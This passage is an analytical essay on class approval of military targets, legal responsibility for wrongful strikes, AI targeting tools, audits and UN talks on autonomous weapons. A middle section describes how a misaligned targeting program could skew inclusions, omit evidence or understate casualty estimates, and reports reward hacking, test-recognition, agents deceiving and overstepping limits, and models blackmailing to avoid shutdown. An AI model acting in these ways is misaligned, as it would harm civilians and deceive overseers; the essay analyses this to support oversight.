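When the target is a person, the chance that the bomb kills him is the same whether he is a fighter or a civilian, so it cancels out. With the lookout's 50 per cent link and an identification that is 90 per cent certain, the effect sought must be worth more than about 0.22 times the harm of killing a civilian by mistake. At 70 per cent certainty, the threshold rises to 0.86 times that harm, almost four times as much. On this reasoning, an army should demand better evidence before attacking junior fighters. One of +972's sources said the opposite happened in Gaza, where officers lowered the software's threshold when they ran short of targets.

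The formula has a weakness when the target is very valuable. If killing a commander were worth 30 times the harm of killing an innocent man, and the commander's death were certain to have the desired effect, the formula would allow an attack on someone with only a 5 per cent chance of being him. That is hard to reconcile with Article 50, or even with Britain's looser version of it. Schmitt and Schauss exclude attacks based on speculation, but they decline to say where speculation ends. The legal scholar Adil Haque sets a clearer minimum. The attacker must be reasonably convinced that the person is a combatant, and the evidence for that must clearly outweigh the evidence against. Above that minimum, Haque requires more certainty for less important targets, up to near certainty for someone with minor administrative duties.

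Circumstances can also change after approval. In another Lieber Institute example, a task force is about to strike an enemy leader on a rural road when he stops to pick up a hitchhiker. One expected civilian casualty may be far below the limit, but the commander still has to weigh the strike again, because an approval given for the class, or even for this man an hour earlier, doesn't cover the passenger.

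### Who answers for a wrong strike?

When one officer approves a class of targets, analysts and software sort possible targets into it, and another officer signs off on the strike, each may have contributed to a wrong strike. Sassòli and Quintin explain that the duties to take precautions fall on states and armed groups, which must organise their forces to comply. Criminal law applies to people who wilfully break the rules, and to their commanders. A strike on the wrong house may therefore be a lawful mistake if the attackers made every feasible check, a violation by the state if they didn't, or a war crime if someone also had the required state of mind.

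For an excessive attack, that state of mind includes knowledge. The ICRC lists among the gravest breaches an indiscriminate attack launched "in the knowledge" that it will cause excessive civilian loss. Splitting the decision among several people can leave none of them with that knowledge. Suppose software identifies a fighter by his phone, but he has given the phone to his brother, and a strike kills the brother and his family. The officer who approved the class of target had never heard of their house. The analysts knew that the software made mistakes but not that it had made one here, and the officer who signed off on the strike believed the identification.

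In the lookout's case, by contrast, the officer who signs knows that the target is a lookout and that the estimate is 18. If that is clearly excessive, he can't say that he lacked the facts, and the limit of 20 doesn't make the strike lawful. The officer who set the limit for lookouts also knew what sort of strike it would permit. Splitting the decision therefore protects the officers much more when a target is misidentified than when the harm is out of proportion to the target.

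How broadly an attack is defined also affects what an attacker can be said to know about it. If intelligence staff expect one name in ten on a list like Lavender's to be wrong, they know that attacking everyone on it would mean thousands of mistaken attacks, but not which ones. If each strike is a separate attack, they may not know that any given strike is unlawful. But a government that treats the campaign as one attack, to count the military advantage of the whole campaign, would find it harder to deny knowing about the campaign's expected errors.

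Under *command responsibility*, a superior who didn't order an unlawful strike can still be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates if he knew about them or had information from which he should have known. The ICRC traces the doctrine's broad outlines to the trials after the Second World War. Its commentary, as cited by the Case Matrix Network, extends responsibility beyond the immediate superior through a hierarchy of control. A general who approved the class could therefore be responsible for a pattern of crimes several levels below him, if he had enough control and information to stop it. But this liability normally requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If everyone below the general made an honest mistake, he may not be criminally liable, even if he ran a bad system.

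People in such a system can't be expected to repeat one another's work. Sassòli and Quintin say that each may trust colleagues to carry out their assigned precautions unless something indicates otherwise. Those who decide on attacks must also set up the system and control it. CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. If so, the commanders had such an indication and could no longer simply trust the database.

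The Pentagon told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". That rules out blaming the software but doesn't identify which person should have caught an error. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, said that an inquiry would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. He thought a commander or their advisers must know where the information comes from.

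The legal question is harder when an ally sorts the targets. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes an Australian commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike. An ally supplied the AI model, and the ally's intelligence staff spent 16 hours building the case. The Australian legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. According to the article, the commander must answer under Australian law for a recommendation he can't fully audit, and published Australian doctrine doesn't yet specify what standard applies.

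A state can be held responsible even if no single officer is found guilty. Under Article 91 of the treaty, a party to a war is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and may owe compensation if it violates the rules. A court would still need to find a violation, and the evidence is often classified. But the court could examine the whole process, including who set the limit, who tested the software and how long reviewers had. If a state could feasibly have given its officers a way to check their targets and didn't, it may have broken Article 57 even if every officer followed the procedure.

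## What could a misaligned AI do within an approved class?

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues an objective other than the one its users intended. An approved class leaves some cases open, and the program that sorts targets decides them. A misaligned program could shift strikes towards some people and away from others through judgements that each look reasonable. It could do this without firing a weapon, nominating anyone outside the approved class or breaking any written rule.

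Nobody has publicly documented a misaligned AI steering real strikes. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several ways targeting software could pursue the wrong objective, but the failures they describe come from experiments. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA noted at the September 2026 hearing, as Oliverio reported, that the US military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful strikes on civilians.

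### Four forms of influence

Some people fit the description of a fighter only loosely. A man may have driven for an armed group two years ago, or share a phone with a cousin who belongs to it. Suppose a program scores 200 such borderline cases, and a careful analyst would put 100 of them in the class. If the program included 140, it would add 40 extra people to the target list. A reviewer who looked at any one of them would see a borderline case, so the bias would show up only in the total.

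The program may also choose what the reviewer reads. Suppose a file contains 12 reports on a man, eight suggesting that he is a fighter and four suggesting that he is a baker who sells bread to fighters. A summary based only on the eight would contain nothing false, but it would omit the evidence that he may be a baker. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on the differences between military AI systems, warns that the way software presents a recommendation may lead people to accept it too readily, even when they make the whole decision themselves.

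Training can produce this kind of result without anyone intending it. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes an experiment in which people watched a robotic arm through a camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which made it look to them as if it had grasped the object.

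Omissions are harder to catch, because a reviewer sees only the targets on the list. If a force can strike 100 targets a day and the program nominates 100 lookouts, an officer may approve them all without learning about a rocket depot in open country. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of software that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. An omission can also keep the officer from following Article 57, which says that an attacker choosing between targets of similar military value should pick the one that endangers civilians least, because that target may not be on the list.

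A casualty estimate can change who decides on a strike. Suppose a general must decide when expected civilian casualties exceed 20, and the program reports 19 for a strike when the true expectation is 26. A mid-ranking officer now decides instead, and weighs 19 casualties against the value of the target. Under the American formula, this 27 per cent underestimate would result from a floor area and a population density that are each about 15 per cent too low, and estimates made in good faith can easily be that far off.

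This would barely change the average estimate. If the true expected figure is between 21 and 26 for 50 of 1,000 strikes, and the program subtracts seven from each of those 50, the wrong officer decides 50 strikes, but the average for all 1,000 falls by only 0.35.

### Three causes that look alike

An estimate of 19 instead of 26 could be an ordinary error. The program may have used an old census, or nobody may have recorded that a second family had moved in. Errors like this occur where the data has gaps, and better data reduces them.

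The same estimate could come from a program that its developers optimised for a poor measure. Suppose a contractor tunes the software to increase the number of targets that officers approve each day. Strikes above the cutoff have to wait for a general, so lower estimates produce a better score. The program could learn to give low estimates without anyone asking for them and without any concept of deception. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. CNAS (2026) gives the example of a model that was told to prevent sorting errors in a list and found that deleting the list guaranteed there would be none.

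Approval is also a poor measure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system may tell its users what they want to hear, for instance by playing down a collateral damage estimate that would complicate the mission.

A system with its own aims would pursue something that nobody rewarded in that task, such as avoiding replacement by a rival program. It might skew its estimates to make its nominations look better than the rival's, and might stop whenever it recognised a test. CNAS notes that a compromised model may behave like a misaligned one, so tampering by an enemy could look much the same from outside.

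The three causes should leave different evidence:

| Evidence | Ordinary error | Poor measure | Aims of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the mistakes | Follows gaps in the data | Improves the score | Serves the aim, even if the score suffers |
| Same case, different cutoff | Same estimate | Estimate may change | Estimate may change |
| More capable version | Usually fewer mistakes | Often better at gaming the measure | Better at pursuing the aim |
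| Tests the system can recognise | Same results as in use | Often similar results | May look better than in use |

The second row can be tested most cleanly. The number of people in a house doesn't depend on who must approve the strike, so a program that estimates 26 when the cutoff is 30 should also estimate 26 when the cutoff is 20. A cluster of real strikes with estimates just under the cutoff is weaker evidence, because staff may have chosen a smaller bomb or a different hour to bring the estimate down.

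If the estimate does change with the cutoff, the auditor still has to determine whether a poor training measure caused the change or the system is pursuing an aim of its own. Developers could remove the suspect measure and retrain the system. If the estimate then stopped changing with the cutoff, that would suggest the measure was the cause. But one such result wouldn't settle the question, because Anthropic found that standard safety training can leave a model well behaved on prompts like those in the training and misaligned on other tasks.

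This evidence is also weaker because the system may recognise when it is being tested. CNAS reports that on some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time, up from less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more. A targeting program built on such a model might pass a replay of old cases and still behave differently in a war.

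### What tests and incidents have found since 2025

There is a lot of evidence that AI systems game the measures used to score them and exceed their instructions, most of it from coding and hacking tasks. There is much less evidence that they pursue aims of their own.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, concluded in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the behaviour extended beyond one model or developer. Written instructions did little to stop it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a METR comparison in which gaming occurred in 80 per cent of attempts, both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95 per cent when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer probably intended. Rogero's survey comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI catastrophe,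 but the figures are METR's.

METR then examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). CNAS summarises one result as agents cheating in at least one in six successful completions of the hardest tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. This pattern fits agents pursuing a poor measure of success much better than agents pursuing an aim of their own.

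METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. The list shows that such incidents happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many runs were uneventful.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. More capable models didn't consistently try more often. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, and some of the models may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, a reviewer can't rely on a model's own explanation to find out whether the model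 followed the rules.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, during a test of whether agents could break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

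The agent was trying to complete the task AISI had set, so this too looks more like the result of a goal with poorly set limits than of an aim of its own. AISI had also made such behaviour easier by allowing internet access, switching off the developers' safety filters and, in some runs, giving instructions that made the task appear impossible within the rules. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents behaved this way when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

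The developers have reported similar problems. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model and examined what it did when human instructions conflicted with what its grading program rewarded. Rogero reports that o3 increasingly favoured the grader as training went on. A targeting AI could face the same conflict, because the rules of engagement are instructions and a count of approved targets could act as the grader. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests.

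A model that learns to game its training tasks may also start to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic found that one such model became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. This is some evidence that training on a poor measure can give a model something closer to a settled aim.

The best-known evidence that AI models may pursue aims of their own is an Anthropic experiment from June 2025, in which leading models in a simulated company often blackmailed an executive who was about to shut them down. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and Anthropic accepted that real deployments were unlikely to combine so many cues. According to CNAS, misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in ordinary use.

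### How far does this carry over to targeting?

Language models already help select targets, as Claude reportedly did in the Iran war, so military systems may inherit some of these tendencies. A model that only ranks sites for an officer has fewer ways to overstep than a coding agent, which takes hundreds of steps, runs programs and may reach the internet. But the ranking model could still favour one site over another without any special access.

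Success is also harder to measure in targeting than in coding. A coding task usually has an automatic check that a model can learn to exploit. In targeting, nobody can quickly score whether a man was a fighter or how many people a strike should have been expected to harm. That removes one easy thing to game, but developers must then train the system on a substitute, such as how often officers accept its recommendations. An officer who can't check a recommendation may accept a wrong one, and training would then reward the system for making it.

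The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* argues that some warnings about military AI are overblown because they rely on tests unlike responsible real-world use. Its main example is research on escalation that used unadapted off-the-shelf models. AISI's incident has a similar limitation, since AISI tested models in a configuration the public can't use. A military version might have more restricted access and better instructions.

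CNAS points out that hidden misalignment is more likely to surface in situations unlike those in training, and that war produces such situations. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work can require secrecy, deception and killing. But there has been little research on whether a military setting makes misbehaviour more or less likely, so the size of any effect is unknown.

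Urgency may lower the standard a system must meet before anyone uses it. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, as quoted by CNAS, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that smaller wars could bring misaligned systems into use and make those systems' failures harder to detect. They call this the most speculative part of their analysis and note that AI-enabled monitoring might improve detection instead.

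The evidence makes it quite likely that a targeting tool built on a current language model would learn to game a badly chosen measure, but it doesn't show how much this would affect real strikes. The evidence that a targeting system could have aims of its own is much weaker, though the possibility is worth testing for.

### Narrow classifiers, human analysts and audits

Many target classifiers do one thing, such as matching a radar signal or the outline of a tank, and pursue no goals, so the fear of independent aims doesn't apply to them. But they can still rely on poor measures of what they are meant to identify. Rogero cites a 2018 study of software trained to find pneumonia in X-rays, which had learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. A target classifier would make the same kind of mistake if it learned to detect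 people who communicate like rescue workers instead of detecting fighters.

Human analysts also skew estimates. A captain whose superior is demanding more targets may choose the lower of two defensible population densities. Software is easier to test for this, because a tester can run the same case a thousand times and change only the cutoff. Many runs would be necessary because small changes in input can substantially change the output of statistical AI, as Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing. Scale remains a concern, since a single program could apply the same bias to every estimate in a war, while fifty analysts have different habits that partly cancel out, and one may report another.

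The best objection to this threat model is that a stable class leaves records. If the criteria, cutoff and software stay the same for months, an auditor can look for a bias that no reviewer could see in a single case. Suppose the auditor has independent estimates for 100 strikes close to the cutoff, and the program's estimate is lower in 70 of them. If errors in either direction were equally likely, 70 or more low estimates would occur less than once in 20,000 audits. The same proportion in a smaller sample, 14 out of 20, would be weak evidence of bias because a result at least that high would occur by chance about once in 17 audits.

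The auditor would have to use the independent estimate to select strikes, because figures just under a cutoff tend to be too low even when errors are random. The result would show a bias but not its cause, since an old census could also make most estimates too low. Rerunning the cases with a different cutoff would help rule out the census as the cause. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) predicts that software will do some of this work by scanning decision logs for signs that a system's objective has shifted.

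These audits depend on records that armies may not keep. A log of nominations doesn't list the people or places a program passed over, unless someone saves the candidates it rejected and the data it searched. According to Oliverio, a Pentagon inspector general's review in May 2026 found that funding for a civilian-harm data platform had ended and that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm. Chapa also warned that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

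A clean audit wouldn't rule out misbehaviour either. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR found it partly reassuring that the model misbehaved so visibly, because this suggested that monitors would also catch something worse. METR added that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour in later models could worry it more, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

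An auditor can assess a class only if its criteria stay the same long enough to produce enough cases to examine. According to one officer, the Israeli army lowered Lavender's threshold in Gaza on days when it ran short of targets. An auditor would have had to treat the names from those days as a separate class, with far fewer cases to examine.

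## Which limits would keep the decision with people?

The first safeguards to consider are limits on what a government may put into a class, because an auditor can examine a class only if it stays the same. Other safeguards make an approval expire or check how people and software apply it.

### Limits on the class

The strictest proposal would allow class approval only for objects that are military by nature. Under Additional Protocol I, an object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, but a house where fighters are sleeping is a target only because of its use, which may end when they leave. A sensor can identify a tank by its shape, but it can't determine why people are in a house.

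Limiting advance approval to military objects would rule out standing permission to bomb junior fighters at home or to attack men only because they behave like fighters. Someone would have to decide on each such strike individually. This would be a heavy burden on an army whose enemy rides motorbikes and keeps rockets in garages, but it would matter less in a war between large armies. Deptula, the retired Air Force general, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a war with China could involve tens of thousands of targets a day, such as an invasion fleet and deeply buried command centres. He was arguing that software for protecting civilians would be of little use there, but his examples also suggest that the limit would hinder commanders least in the wars where they most need speed.

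Even a tank can be the wrong target if its crew has surrendered or if it is parked against a block of flats. Limiting the area and duration of a weapon's search makes such cases less likely. Suppose a civilian lorry that a weapon would mistake for a military one enters the search area once every ten hours on average. A weapon that searches for one hour has about a 10 per cent chance of meeting such a lorry, and one that searches for a day has a 91 per cent chance. But an enemy who knows about the time limit can hide until it has passed.

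A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage from a repeated mistake. If a swarm's software misidentifies a common type of tractor as a rocket launcher, a cap of five means somebody must review the results after five strikes. The cap would not protect the drivers of those five tractors. It is also hard to apply under jamming, when commanders most want autonomy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. A drone that reached its cap with no radio link would have to stop attacking, even with real launchers in view.

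### Limits on the approval

A class approval can outlast the emergency that justified it. Israel issued its order of 7 October 2023 while attackers were still inside the country. If the order had expired after three days, the high command would have had to justify continuing to risk 20 civilians to kill a junior fighter.

A senior commander can renew approval for a class of targets in much less time than it takes to approve every strike. Deptula recalls that early in the Afghan war, nobody could drop a bomb without the consent of the four-star general in charge. In 2015, planners told him that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. A general who renews ten classes a week makes ten decisions, whether they cover 50 strikes or 5,000. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that armies change how they delegate authority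 so that they can target faster, with robust safeguards. Renewal suits that aim because it doesn't delay individual strikes.

Renewal could become a formality. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation into the preparations for the Iran war, when American staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets. Work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts took days. If one panel had spent five eight-hour days on 1,000 targets, it would have had less than two and a half minutes for each. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, describes the same problem: once there are more targets than any operator can review, the process is human-checked in name only.

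A general who sees the same summary every week will probably keep renewing approval for the class. Renewal is a stronger check if the approval lapses by default and the general must first see new evidence, such as how many targets sorted into the class turned out not to belong there.

A cutoff for single strikes lets an officer approve any number of attacks just below it. A *cumulative casualty ceiling* addresses this by limiting the combined expected casualties of the strikes he approves. If the ceiling were 100 a week, a local commander could order five strikes at 19 expected casualties each, or 50 at two each, before the next one had to go to his superior. This gives him a reason to look for less harmful strikes early in the week.

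It may also give him a reason to use up the allowance, which was Schmitt's worry about Israel's daily cap of 500. A ceiling, like the cutoff, is only as reliable as the estimates. If each strike counted against the allowance at the estimate or the later count, whichever is higher, poor estimates would use it up faster.

### Checks on the sorting

A second, independent source is the best protection against errors like the one in Minab, where the database, the coordinates and the old photograph all matched. Palantir, the maker of Maven, has shown a tool that might have helped, called Collateral Concern Check. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always checks the no-strike list, which can be out of date, and users can add sources such as phone locations or recent photographs from social media.

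The users also choose the search radius, the sources and the number of checks. A commander in a hurry could meet the requirement by searching a small radius and using only the no-strike list. A rule would therefore have to specify at least one source that wasn't used to nominate the target. Even then, the check finds civilian places but doesn't show whether a man with a fighter's phone is the fighter or his brother.

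A *separate casualty estimator* would help guard against a bias towards approval, which can affect both target nominations and harm forecasts if one program produces both. A second team or program could make its own forecast without knowing the cutoff or who would have to approve the strike, and the force could then use the higher of the two figures.

In the earlier example of 100 strikes with 12 expected casualties each, random errors produced estimates of nine or 15, and 50 strikes stayed with the local commander by mistake. Adding a second estimator whose errors were unrelated to the first's would cut that number to 25, because a strike would stay with the local commander only if both estimates were nine. But it would also increase needless referrals. Among 100 strikes with eight expected casualties each and estimates of five or 11, the number needlessly referred upward would rise from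 50 to 75. If both estimators used the same population table, they would share its mistakes, and the second would add very little.

*Logged refusals* would show whether reviewers ever refuse a strike, how long they take to decide and why they refuse. The reasons matter because some good refusals have nothing to do with whether the target is valid. In 2010 the American pilot Houston Cantwell saw gunmen in an Afghan town firing on a US convoy. The rules allowed him to bomb their positions, but he held off because he feared for the people in nearby buildings. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the positions. If a log recorded only whether the target was valid, his decision would look like a mistake.

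Logging takes a minute or two per case, and officers may tailor their entries to suit the inspector if they think a refusal will count against them. Commanders could still give a legislature the totals without revealing any target. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) covers what American lawmakers should ask about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

*Counting deaths and comparing them with the estimates* is the only one of these checks that tests the forecast against what happened. Suppose 200 strikes had a combined estimate of 800 casualties, and investigators later confirm 1,300. The estimates were clearly too low, and the true total is probably higher still, since investigators usually miss some people. A count of 600 would prove much less, because the investigators might not have reached every site.

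Finding out whether strikes harmed civilians requires investigators, access and a government that wants to know. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Trump administration had sought to close the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but could not do so until Congress changed the law. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

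### Auditing a sample of 60

An audit can show whether a whole list is bad without anyone reviewing all of it. If 5 per cent of sorted targets are wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen target is right is 0.95. The chance that 60 are all right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 0.046. So the sample contains at least one error about 95 per cent of the time:

**1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954**

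The same size of sample does much worse when errors are rarer:

| Share of targets that are wrong | Chance that 60 include an error | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If three-fifths of the errors come from an old database that the auditor also uses, only 2 per cent of the targets will look wrong to the auditor, and the chance of finding an error falls from 95 to 70 per cent.

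At an hour per target, auditing 60 targets takes 60 hours, while reviewing all 1,000 takes 1,000 hours. But the audit would find only about three of the 50 wrong targets. The other 47 would stay on the list unless someone saw the result and stopped to fix the sorting.

The commander should therefore decide in advance how many errors would suspend the class. If a single error were enough, a list that is 99 per cent correct would be suspended almost half the time. Waiting for three errors would suspend that list only about 2 per cent of the time, but a list that is 95 per cent correct would also pass about four times in ten. A larger sample eases this trade-off but takes more hours.

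Israel's reported check of Lavender shows why the acceptable error rate matters. The sample was far larger than 60 and found the errors, but the army accepted a rate of one in ten.

### The UN talks

The *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons under it for more than a decade. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

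In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. According to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*, the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon.

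The conference ended early on 21 November without adopting that proposal. It gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding.

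Russia did the most to weaken the outcome. Diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) said its procedural objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled. The United States also resisted committing to a binding treaty, but diplomats told the Guardian that its delegates, unlike Russia's, looked for wording everyone could accept. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's report, lists China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. It is inconsistent about Europe, counting European states as supporters but also saying that Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement.

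Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty elsewhere, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. That would remove Russia's veto, but Russia, Israel and the United States could decline to join.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended binding rules to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The rules would restrict other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the area, duration and scale of their use, and requiring human supervision. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Three days later, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the Security Council that no weapon or technology should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

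### Washington and London

The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report that June. A chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and a possible need for "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of war.

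If a human only monitored the system, a strike would go ahead unless somebody stopped it, as in the Patriot's automatic mode. The doctrine describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. It warns against over-reliance on AI, says more about reducing civilian harm than earlier editions did, and keeps commanders responsible. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

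Guidelines of that kind could appear in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, whose current standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The June 2026 presidential memorandum allowed 90 days for an update. That period ended in September, and no revised directive appeared to be public by early October. Officials may have met the deadline without publishing the update, since the April doctrine also stayed out of public view for about two months.

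War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western armies can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. It says allied governments should agree which judgements must stay human before they fully integrate AI systems. A revised directive would be an obvious place for the United States to set out those judgements. It could require expiry dates or a second source, but it could also relax the wording to match the doctrine.

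Britain's policy, published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (in.gr, 2026) relays a Financial Times interview in which the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said it must be possible to remove the human when necessary, because adversaries won't accept the same constraints. He said this was consistent with the policy, and he may be right, since the policy doesn't say what involvement a given context requires.

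Meanwhile, Britain is building the software. In January 2026 the defence ministry named 26 companies for its Asgard programme, which will give land forces faster targeting and decision support, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. A larger project, the Digital Targeting Web, is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the services. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026, says the government promised a first working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027, backed by more than £1 billion. The paper finds strong foundations but gaps in implementation. It recommends tests at realistic scale, which would be a good chance to measure how many planted errors reviewers catch.

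Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an American think tank's estimate that AI could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Not all of the decisions would be strikes, but that leaves little time to consult a second source.

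In December the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that Britain had joined the UN consensus on preparing an instrument on autonomous weapons. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* notes that Britain had previously considered existing law sufficient. Pollard repeated that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but did not say how much time or information they should have.

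### Would a treaty approve classes too?

A treaty that let autonomous weapons attack only tanks, radars and other military objects would rely on class approval, because nobody would sign off on each tank. A critic of class approval who supports such a treaty therefore seems to accept the practice for some targets while rejecting it for others.

A treaty would limit which classes of target a government may approve, but it would not itself approve an attack. A commander would still have to decide whether to use the weapon, and existing law would still apply. This would only partly keep the decision with people, because the treaty's supporters accept letting a weapon select the particular tank.

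The better reply is that classes differ in how much they leave the sorting to decide, and in whether anyone can check the result:

| Class | What the sorting must establish | Can the answer change before impact? | What investigators can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile closing on a warship | Speed and direction | Hardly ever | Radar recordings |
| Tank of a listed model, in a set area, for one hour | Shape and position | Yes, if the crew surrenders | Wreckage and the weapon's log |
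| Member of an armed group | A person's role, which no sensor measures directly | Yes, if he is wounded, surrenders or has left the group | Often only the data that selected him |

The tank lies between the other two, which is why the limits on time and area matter so much there.

A supporter of autonomy could answer that better software will make the last class as easy to check as the first. If a program had identified fighters correctly in thousands of independently audited cases, the objection about identification would be much weaker. But knowing that a man was a fighter wouldn't show whether he was surrendering, and proportionality would still need a separate judgement. The Red Cross and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, so more accurate software might not change their position.

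A narrow class can also grow. Governments may agree on tanks, then add military lorries, then any lorry that carries supplies for troops, and each addition leaves more to be decided when objects are sorted into the class. Even a class that looks narrow may be broad in practice. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to match a descending Tornado jet.

The larger gap is that such a treaty might not cover systems like Lavender, which only listed people for officers to approve. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so a treaty could ban those that target people and still allow officers to approve targets from a list. It might even encourage this practice, because a government could keep a weapon outside the ban by having someone press a button for each target. To close the gap, states would have to set conditions for the sign-off, including that the person approving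 has independent information, enough time and real power to refuse.
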